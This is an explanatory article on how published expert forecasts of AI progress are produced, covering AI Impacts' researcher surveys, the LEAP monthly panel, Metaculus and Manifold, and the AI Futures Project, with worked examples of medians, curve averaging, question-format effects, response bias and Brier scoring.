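# Published expert forecasts of AI progress: how the figures are made, whom they influence and what they add

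## What figures are published, and what do they say?

Several organisations publish forecasts of the year by which artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at all tasks, and as of late 2026 these forecasts differ by decades. In one large survey, one group of AI researchers gave 2042, while another group, asked a differently worded question, gave 2098. A panel of experts gave 2050, users of a forecasting website gave 2032, and a small research group expects AI to take over the work of AI research in 2027. These are consensus figures, meaning that each is a single number summarising several people's forecasts, whether or not those people agree.

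### Who publishes them

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who publish in the leading AI journals and conferences when they expect various milestones. The results of the fourth round, collected in December 2024, appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, gives a central date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gives 2098 for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Other surveys are open to anyone. The 2025 edition of one, on the website AI Digest, produced a median of 2030 for AI that is better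 than humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

A standing panel answers questions repeatedly over time. The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every month the institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. That accuracy may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had. Because the panel keeps its members, a change in the figure can be traced to people changing their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and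 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, although AI advanced a good deal in those nine months.

On forecasting platforms, anyone with an account can enter a forecast and revise it later. The best-known figure is on Metaculus, whose users have been forecasting the arrival of a "general AI system" since August 2020. The site combines their entries into a "community prediction". Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,741 forecasters and a median of July 2032 in August 2025. On prediction markets, people buy and sell shares that pay out according to the outcome, and the price serves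 as the forecast. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the Metaculus question, stood at 2036 in April 2026. That figure is an expected year, which is an average, so it is not strictly comparable with the Metaculus median.

Finally, a few small teams publish their own median forecasts, with their names and reasoning attached. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates several times a year. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Much of the case rested on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems,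 from the research nonprofit METR. It measures the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers, and the forecast dates had become only slightly earlier.

The team's large revision came in November, after METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI itself. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the team's response in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the team's forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher", able to do every part of AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030.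 The team members also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

These are the views of a few people, and others who follow the same evidence are more cautious. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), many premises of these arguments remain hotly contested, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, so outsiders cannot check it.

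### The latest figures side by side

| Source | When asked | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Published AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Published AI researchers, from the same sample | FAOL: every occupation could be fully automated | 2098 |
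| LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most panelists agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Same event, same assumption | 2047 |
| Metaculus | Reading of August 2025; users can revise at any time | 1,741 users | One AI system passes a set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test and robotic assembly | July 2032 |
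| AI Futures Project, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The project's own forecasters | Superhuman AI Researcher, assuming no deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. An AI that can do all of AI research might exist for years before machines can do every physical job more cheaply than a person. The Metaculus question is about another event. For it to occur, a single system must pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine, and must also show robotic skill and broad expertise.

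But definitions do not explain why LEAP's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is eight years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Machines that met the AI Impacts definition would do nearly all of this and the physical work as well, so one would expect LEAP's date to be earlier. The difference must come from who answered, how the organisers asked the question, or the requirement that most panelists acknowledge the event.

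The 56-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is stranger, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it seems that they could automate every occupation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post on the previous round, explains that AI Impacts has put the two questions to different participants. Few if any respondents therefore had to reconcile the two answers. The survey's authors say that the reason is unclear, and that differences in definition and wording may contribute.

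*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, reaches a similar view of the field as a whole. It attributes some of the disagreement to definitions, and adds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

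The assumptions attached to a figure also matter, and they tend to fall away when someone repeats it. LEAP's 2050 applies only if the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so a person who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, not 50%. The same experts give 2065 as the year by which the conditional chance reaches 75%, which works out at 60% overall. The year at which the overall chance passes 50% would then fall in the later 2050s. (This is only a rough conversion, since medians taken across a panel do not multiply exactly.)

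### Medians and probability distributions

The median is the middle value when all the answers are in order. Suppose five forecasters name 2028, 2031, 2042, 2070 and 2110. The median is 2042, and the mean, or ordinary average, is about 2056. If the last forecaster changes 2110 to 2500, the mean rises to about 2134 and the median is still 2042. Publishers of AI forecasts mostly prefer the median for this reason.

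*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an influential early survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. In 2012 and 2013, they invited 549 people from four groups to answer a short questionnaire, and 170 did. They defined HLMI more modestly than AI Impacts later would, as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers raised the mean by about four decades. They could also answer "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both the median and the mean. This hardly matters for the 50% date, where seven people answered "never", but it matters more for the 90% date, where 28 did and the published median is 2075.

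Müller and Bostrom asked for three dates, for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, because a single year is a poor description of what a forecaster believes. A probability distribution describes it more fully by spreading the chances over all the possible years. For example, the Metaculus forecast of August 2025 put a 25% chance on a general AI system before the end of November 2027, 50% before July 2032 and 75% before December 2041, with 1.4% after 2199. Someone who reads only "2032" will miss that the forecast gave a one-in-four chance of arrival within about two years and the same chance of a wait of more than sixteen. A planner may most need the early part of the distribution. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 2023 AI Impacts round, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and also a 10% chance by 2027.

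The word "median" can refer to the year at which a single forecaster's probability reaches 50%, or to the middle answer across a group. Many headline figures are both. The AI Digest survey, for instance, takes each participant's median year and publishes the median of those. AI Impacts instead merges the individual answers into one combined forecast and reports the year at which that forecast reaches 50%.

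### A median is not agreement

If half of a group expects HLMI in 2030 and the other half in 2054, the median is 2042, a year nobody in the group expects. A group whose forecasts cluster tightly around 2042 could have the same median, so the median alone does not show whether forecasters agree.

Real answers look more like those of the divided group. AI Impacts noted in its summary of the 2023 round that individuals disagreed a lot about the dates. In the 2024 round, when asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of researchers chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. If these answers are ordered from slow to fast, the middle one is the current pace, which was the least popular of the three. The researchers' estimates of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent and severe loss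 of human power, also varied widely. The median was 10%, but about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

The make-up of a group can also determine its median. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median was 2050 for both the 100 most cited AI authors and the members of a Greek AI association, 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2040 for people who had attended conferences devoted to building general AI. This last group had the highest response rate and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The overall median was also 2040, earlier than the medians of the other three groups.

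### From occasional polls to monthly panels

Müller and Bostrom cite two earlier polls. The AI researcher Donald Michie published one, of 67 British and American computer scientists, in 1973. In the other, a vote at a 2006 conference, 41% of those answering thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Later surveys were larger and more frequent. AI Impacts had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Its HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 round and, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), still 2059 in the 2022 round. It dropped to 2047 a year later and to 2042 in the 2024 round. The Metaculus date had fallen even faster, from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by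 2026* (2023), though by August 2025 it had moved some months later. LEAP began its panel surveys in the summer of 2025, and in April 2026 the AI Futures Project announced tentative plans to update its dates every quarter.

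## How do the answers of AI researchers become one date?

AI Impacts calculates its date for HLMI from an online survey in which each researcher gives three numbers. The analysts turn each person's numbers into a curve, average the curves, and find the year at which the average reaches 50%. Respondents don't see their curves. Most of these steps involve a choice, and some of the choices move the date by decades.

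### The invitation and the questions

For the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 responses (10%). The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake and analysed the answers of the remaining 1,580. Researchers gave these answers in December 2024, so the newest forecasts in the series are two years old.

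*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the fullest account of the method and covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Katja Grace describes all four rounds as very similar. In 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They offered $50 for a form that took a median of 16 minutes, because people offered money in a pilot had responded at a substantially higher rate than those who were not. A total of 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted.

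To keep the form short, the software gives each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023 the analysts had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Other questions covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song.

Every question about dates comes in two forms, and the software assigns each person at random to one of them for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents say how many years it will take until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years form, they say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL the last period is 50 years. The 40 was a slip in an early round, and the organisers have kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.)

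Both forms collect the same information, three points on a curve of probability against time. People's forecasts for HLMI depend heavily on which form they get, which would not happen if they had settled views about its timing. In 2023 the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among people given the fixed-probabilities form, and after 34 years among those given the fixed-years form. A survey with only one of the forms would have published a date of about 2040 or about 2057. AI Impacts pools the two groups to arrive at 2047.

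The raw answers differ in the same way, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published on its website. Among people asked for a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among people asked for the probability within a fixed number of years, the median chance of HLMI was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only for the 40-year period. The gap was wider for FAOL. People asked for a number of years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, while those given fixed years put the median chance within 50 years at 10%. The fixed-years form produced later dates in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds.

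### From three answers to a curve

Before any calculation, the analysts clean the data. In 2023 they threw out answers from about 200 people who gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They also changed "2033" to 10 when someone typed it where the form wanted a number of years, and replaced "never" with 100 million years.

The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This is a family of curves with two adjustable settings, which determine how quickly a curve climbs from zero on the day of the survey towards 100%. The analysts choose the settings that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three probabilities. This gives them a probability for every year, which they need to combine the answers of someone who said 10, 20 and 40 years with those of someone who said 8, 25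 and 60.

A gamma distribution has two settings, so its curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. As a result, some respondents are assigned forecasts they did not give. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to roughly 5,000 to 1. He estimates that the fit is extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. But when he used curves that pass through all three points instead, the combined forecast hardly changed.

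### From many curves to one

The step that matters more is the aggregation, the rule that turns many forecasts into one. AI Impacts averages probabilities, year by year. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI arrives by year t, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for n people, the combined forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

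Suppose three respondents, Ann, Ben and Carla, each spread their probability evenly over a range of years. Ann's range is 2026 to 2034, Ben's is 2030 to 2060 and Carla's is 2030 to 2170.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the range | 2030 | 2045 | 2100 | 2058 |
| Chance of HLMI by 2034 | 100% | 13% | 3% | 39% |
| Chance of HLMI by 2042 | 100% | 40% | 9% | 50% |
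| Chance of HLMI by 2060 | 100% | 100% | 21% | 74% |

Averaging the curves gives a date of about 2042. The median of the three midpoints is 2045, and their mean is 2058. All three are reasonable summaries of the same beliefs, but they span 16 years. The averaged curve gives the earliest date here because Ann's probability reaches 100% by 2034. For the average to reach 50%, the three probabilities must add up to 150 percentage points. Ann contributes 100, so Ben and Carla need only 50 between them, and most of those come from Ben.

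Extreme answers distort an average of years more than an average of probabilities. If Carla changed her answer to "never", the mean of the midpoints would become infinite, but the averaged curve would still reach 50% in 2045 and then level off at 67%. In the real data, by Adamczewski's figures, the plain mean of the answers for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers or wrote "never".

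However, averaging makes the combined forecast more spread out than a typical member's, and its early part can come from a minority of the group. In the example, the combined curve reaches 10% in 2028 entirely because of Ann, since Ben and Carla both think HLMI impossible before 2030. It reaches 90% only in 2128, because of Carla. Using the middle of the three probabilities in each year instead of their average would put the 10% date at 2033 and the 90% date at 2057.

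People also often quote a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 from the 2023 round. The raw answers only partly support reading this as the typical researcher's view. Respondents asked for a number of years gave a median of five years for a 10% chance, which means 2028. Those asked for a probability gave a median of 10% for the next ten years, which means 2033.

### Four rounds, and two dates in each

The table shows the year in which each round's combined forecast reached 50%. The project's publications differ by a year or two on the 2016 and 2022 figures.

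| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2137 | about 76 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The wording of the questions has barely changed, so whatever pushes the answers early or late in one round should do much the same in the next. This makes changes between rounds easier to trust than the dates themselves. The 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 has held up under several checks. The 2022 round covered only two conferences, but in 2023 the people who published at those two gave an HLMI date within a few months of everyone else's. Among people given the fixed-probabilities form, the fall was far too large to be due to chance. Even the form that produced the later date in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years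 in the pooled 2022 forecast.

The FAOL series is less reliable. Its date moved 27 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier within 14 months, and only 202 people supplied the 2022 figure. The 10% dates for HLMI also moved less steadily than the headline date, from 2025 in the first round to 2029 and then 2027.

In every round, the FAOL date has been at least half a century later than the HLMI date, although the two events seem nearly the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not claim to know why, but it points to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Without that instruction, someone who thinks a war or a collapse is fairly likely would give a later date, though it is hard to believe that this accounts for a gap of half a century.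 The other difference is that people who get the FAOL question first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that will be among the last to go and forecast a date for that too. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they reach the question about all occupations, whereas people who get the HLMI question may be picturing tasks in general.

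That second explanation seems the more promising, but it is incomplete. In the 2023 results, the date for AI doing every human task was earlier than the dates for two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher. Respondents gave the occupation dates before being asked to think of the last job to be automated. Asking about occupations seems to produce later answers from the start, perhaps because people imagine everything a surgeon does in a day, including the parts nobody would list as a task.

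The survey also asks researchers how far their own area of AI has come towards human level since they started working in it, which gives a rough third estimate. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level 19 years after 2023. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, since nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

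### What a reanalysis changed

If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, publishing two dates encourages readers to pick one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it fits how the figure is usually reported. Readers mostly see the earlier date and never learn that a question with nearly the same meaning produced a much later one.

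To fix this, he treated the two as one question. He pooled the answers, giving equal weight to each version, and took the middle probability in each year instead of the average. The result is a 20% chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. In the original analysis, the HLMI curve reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051 and did not reach 80% until 2843.

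The same answers can therefore give 2047 or 2073. Almost all of the difference comes from including FAOL, because when Adamczewski kept the two questions apart, his 50% dates were very similar to the original ones. His use of the middle probability mainly makes the forecast more concentrated, as it did with Ann, Ben and Carla.

He has moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, but very low confidence that the middle probability is better than the average. Some forecasting researchers recommend a third rule, the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds given by all n people and taking the nth root. Its advantage is that it responds more to extreme forecasts than the average does. If two people say 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the average falls only to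 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to about 1.0%. But the rule fails if anyone says 0% or 100%, as many respondents did, because a single 0% makes the whole result 0%. No way of combining these forecasts is neutral, and the analyst has to decide how seriously to take people who claim to be certain.

One objection to pooling the questions is that 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that cannot both be right. The date is too late if the HLMI respondents have thought sensibly, and too early if the FAOL respondents have. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion undefined or unstable. He replies that AI Impacts already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, which also disagree, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle must reject the original dates too. The reply is fair, but it equally supports publishing four dates,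 one for each question in each form.

His strongest recommendation, which does not depend on any of this, is to show how much the respondents disagree. In his pooled data, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The narrow band around the curve in the original charts shows how precisely the survey has measured the average, but a casual reader could take it for the range of opinion. The band gets narrower with more respondents, even if they disagree as much as ever. For the year 2100, the FAOL answers form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so almost nobody's answer is close to the average.

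AI Impacts responded to this criticism by publishing the reanalysis and planned to use Adamczewski's code for later survey rounds. The 2024 results still give separate dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

### Percentages and "1 in X"

A change of format can have a far larger effect when the probability may be very small. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's median estimate was about 750,000 times lower, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 15 million.

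These were members of the public, and they may have had no real opinion about the question. Still, the result raises doubts about the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers give their own extinction estimates as percentages. The survey does test other changes of wording. In 2023 it used three versions of the question, one of them limited to the next 100 years, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. But researchers answered every version with a percentage, so the similar medians don't show how they would answer on another scale.

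Grace replies in the FAQ that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would type 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant a tiny number. People who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI, and have presumably dealt with other small probabilities, give somewhat higher answers than the rest. As far as Grace knows, nobody has repeated the original test, and which format gives better estimates is a separate question.

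These points are reasonable, and they make it unlikely that the 5% median is merely a typing problem. But researchers might still give a different figure after seeing the odds of death by lightning. The survey could easily test this by giving a random tenth of its respondents the other format. The problem affects the dates less, because they depend on probabilities around 50%, for which a percentage is a natural scale. The gap between 17 and 34 years is a more relevant warning about the dates.

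### Who answers, and who does not

Some critics reject the AI Impacts survey because so few people respond. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts answers that this is normal for a survey of its kind. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way got 4%.

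This shows that the organisers did a competent job, but not that the result is representative. A low response rate biases the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who do not, and in that case a much higher rate can mislead too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* therefore looks for signs of a difference by comparing random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not on gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer. Women were about two-thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

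Most of these traits had no significant connection with the forecasts. Region was the only one significantly connected with the dates. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a sample with a representative share of them would give a slightly earlier date.

The more specific worry is that people with strong opinions about AI are more likely to respond. Sarma and colleagues list selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys because researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented. Critics of the extinction figure suspect instead that people who are worried about AI are keener to take part. Grace accepts that this is probably true of AI safety researchers, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. The survey invitation does not mention risk. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had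 thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% had thought that much about when such machines would arrive. Among those who had thought about the impacts "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

This last check is the best of them, because it removes the suspected volunteers altogether and the answer stays the same. But the result also suggests that the figure rests largely on people who have not thought about the subject, and one may wonder what their estimate is worth. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's 2024 summary of the results, one reader similarly doubted that such a broad group could all be experts. Another replied that the survey was meant to reach people who publish machine learning research, and that nobody had claimed they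 had special expertise about risk.

Grace also addresses the suspicion that sceptics gave up halfway, when they saw what the questions were about. About 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, and respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Even in the worst case, where everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the median answer to that question would still have been 5%, which answers the suspicion. No such calculation is possible for the 85% who never started, because if all of them disagreed with the respondents, the true median could be almost anything.

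There is little evidence on why people declined. In 2024 the organisers gave those who did a link where they could explain their reasons. Of the tens of thousands who received it, 12 replied, and two of those mentioned wanting to prevent harmful consequences of this kind of research. Grace suggests that a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the additional respondents answer differently.

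The organisers have no rebuttal for one missing group, people at the companies building the most advanced AI. They think the survey probably underrepresents these people, because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its addresses. Even among the researchers invited in 2023, those in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The heads of the leading companies expect much faster progress than the median expert does, according to LEAP results that Portfolio cites. If their staff agree with them, including more of those staff would bring the HLMI date forward. It is less clear whether this would also make the date more accurate, because these people have seen systems that nobody else has, but they also work for companies that gain from the belief that such systems are close.

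A final complaint is that the questions lead the respondent. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part for this reason. AI Impacts says it tests new questions on researchers who think aloud as they answer. It adds that half the respondents in 2023 had to consider everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, and that the other main question about extinction comes at the end.

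This answers a complaint about the order of the questions better than one about their content. The survey asks people to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to judge how good or bad it will be. It also presents an argument for a runaway acceleration of technology and another for the danger of machines that pursue the wrong goals, and asks whether they are right without giving the case against them. A researcher who finds the whole subject misguided could reasonably feel that there was no good place to say so. The questions about dates are more neutral, and anyone who thinks HLMI will never arrive can write "never". But if people like Dietterich tend to expect it late or not at all, and decline the survey because of its other questions, their absence also makes the published date earlier.

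## How do standing panels, platforms and markets produce their figures?

AI Impacts writes to a new list of researchers for each survey round and hears from most of them only once. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, chose a few hundred people for its expert panel, LEAP. It pays them by the year and asks them for forecasts every month. Metaculus and the prediction markets let anyone take part.

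### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, a smaller and more senior group than everyone who publishes in machine learning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it looked for them in four fields. For computer science, it invited the most cited authors in each age group and researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences. For economics, it invited people who had written heavily cited work on AI and technology, members of an established panel of American economists, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI. In industry, it looked for contributors to the largest and best-performing AI models and for technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. In policy, it picked researchers at random from 62 think tanks or think-tank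 programmes. It also asked invitees to recommend others, including two they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

By the third monthly survey, 339 experts had completed at least one: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more diligent than the average American.

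LEAP also has the problem of experts declining to take part. The lists for the four fields grew to about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people, or roughly 7%, had taken part by the third survey. Most of the other experts presumably came through recommendations. The institute knows enough about the people it invited to compare them with those who answered. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The definition of ties was broad and included anyone working on AI safety. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered.

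The institute corrects for this by weighting the answers so that the panel resembles the original list of invitees in age, experience, gender, continent, education and these two affiliations. The four fields also get equal weight. As a result, a laboratory employee's answer counts about twice as much as it would without weighting. Murphy and colleagues report that the weighting leaves the main results unchanged.

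This is good evidence that effective altruists are not shifting the medians in one direction. It is weaker evidence about laboratory employees, because they make up 8% of the panel, fewer than 30 people, and weighting assumes that those who joined think like those who did not.

### What a monthly survey contains

Each survey, or "wave", has five or six forecasting questions. Experts are paid $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

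Panelists see each question with background information, recent data where any exist, and the rule the institute will use to settle it. For some questions, they give the probability of an event. For quantities, such as the share of work hours in which people use generative AI, they usually give three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The first wave covered a mathematics benchmark, driverless taxis, employment, the general pace of AI progress and AI's effect on society. It also included an open question about the main weaknesses of AI systems, and the institute turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the second wave.

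Later waves have often asked for conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, in which panelists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An overall estimate alone would not show how much the forecast depends on the pace of progress.

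The same wave shows how narrow a settlement rule can be. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. A reader who had seen the forecast without the rule might reasonably have thought the event had just happened.

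Background information can also mislead the panel. For the question on work hours, panelists saw a current figure of 2%, from an early version of a study, and the median expert forecast 18% for 2030. A revised version put the current figure at about 4.1%, so the published forecast is a little more than a fourfold rise, not the ninefold rise panelists believed they were predicting. They might have given a higher number if they had seen the revised figure. The institute dropped another question, about AI in schools, because panelists had understood it in opposite ways.

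Panelists explain each forecast in writing. Experts averaged 92 words per explanation, and superforecasters tended to write more. People and language models judge the explanations, and the best win prizes. The institute keeps the criteria secret so that panelists can't write to please the judges. The explanations help show why people with access to the same news disagree. On the pace of progress, one expert wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

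There are also prizes for accuracy, which depend on proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, forecasters can expect their best score if they report what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, the institute uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If someone believes that an event has a 30% chance and reports a probability p, the expected score is

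0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

If a person believes an event has a 30% chance, their expected Brier score is lowest, at 0.21, when they report 30%. If they report 10% to seem more decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.25. Murphy and colleagues note that a prize only for the top performers can undo this incentive to report honestly, because an extreme forecast then becomes a way to finish first.

### Medians and pooled distributions

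For most questions, the published figure is the median of the experts' own 50% values, after weighting.

The institute also publishes a "pooled distribution", which shows both how unsure each expert is and how far the experts disagree. It fits a curve to each person's three numbers, much as AI Impacts does, and averages the curves. The spread of the result then splits into two parts. If expert i has an average expectation μᵢ, a variance σᵢ² and a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and μ is the average for the whole panel, then

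total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The total variance is the average variance within each expert's forecast (uncertainty) plus the variance between the experts' expected values (disagreement). Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Uncertainty and disagreement are then both 100, so each accounts for half of the total.

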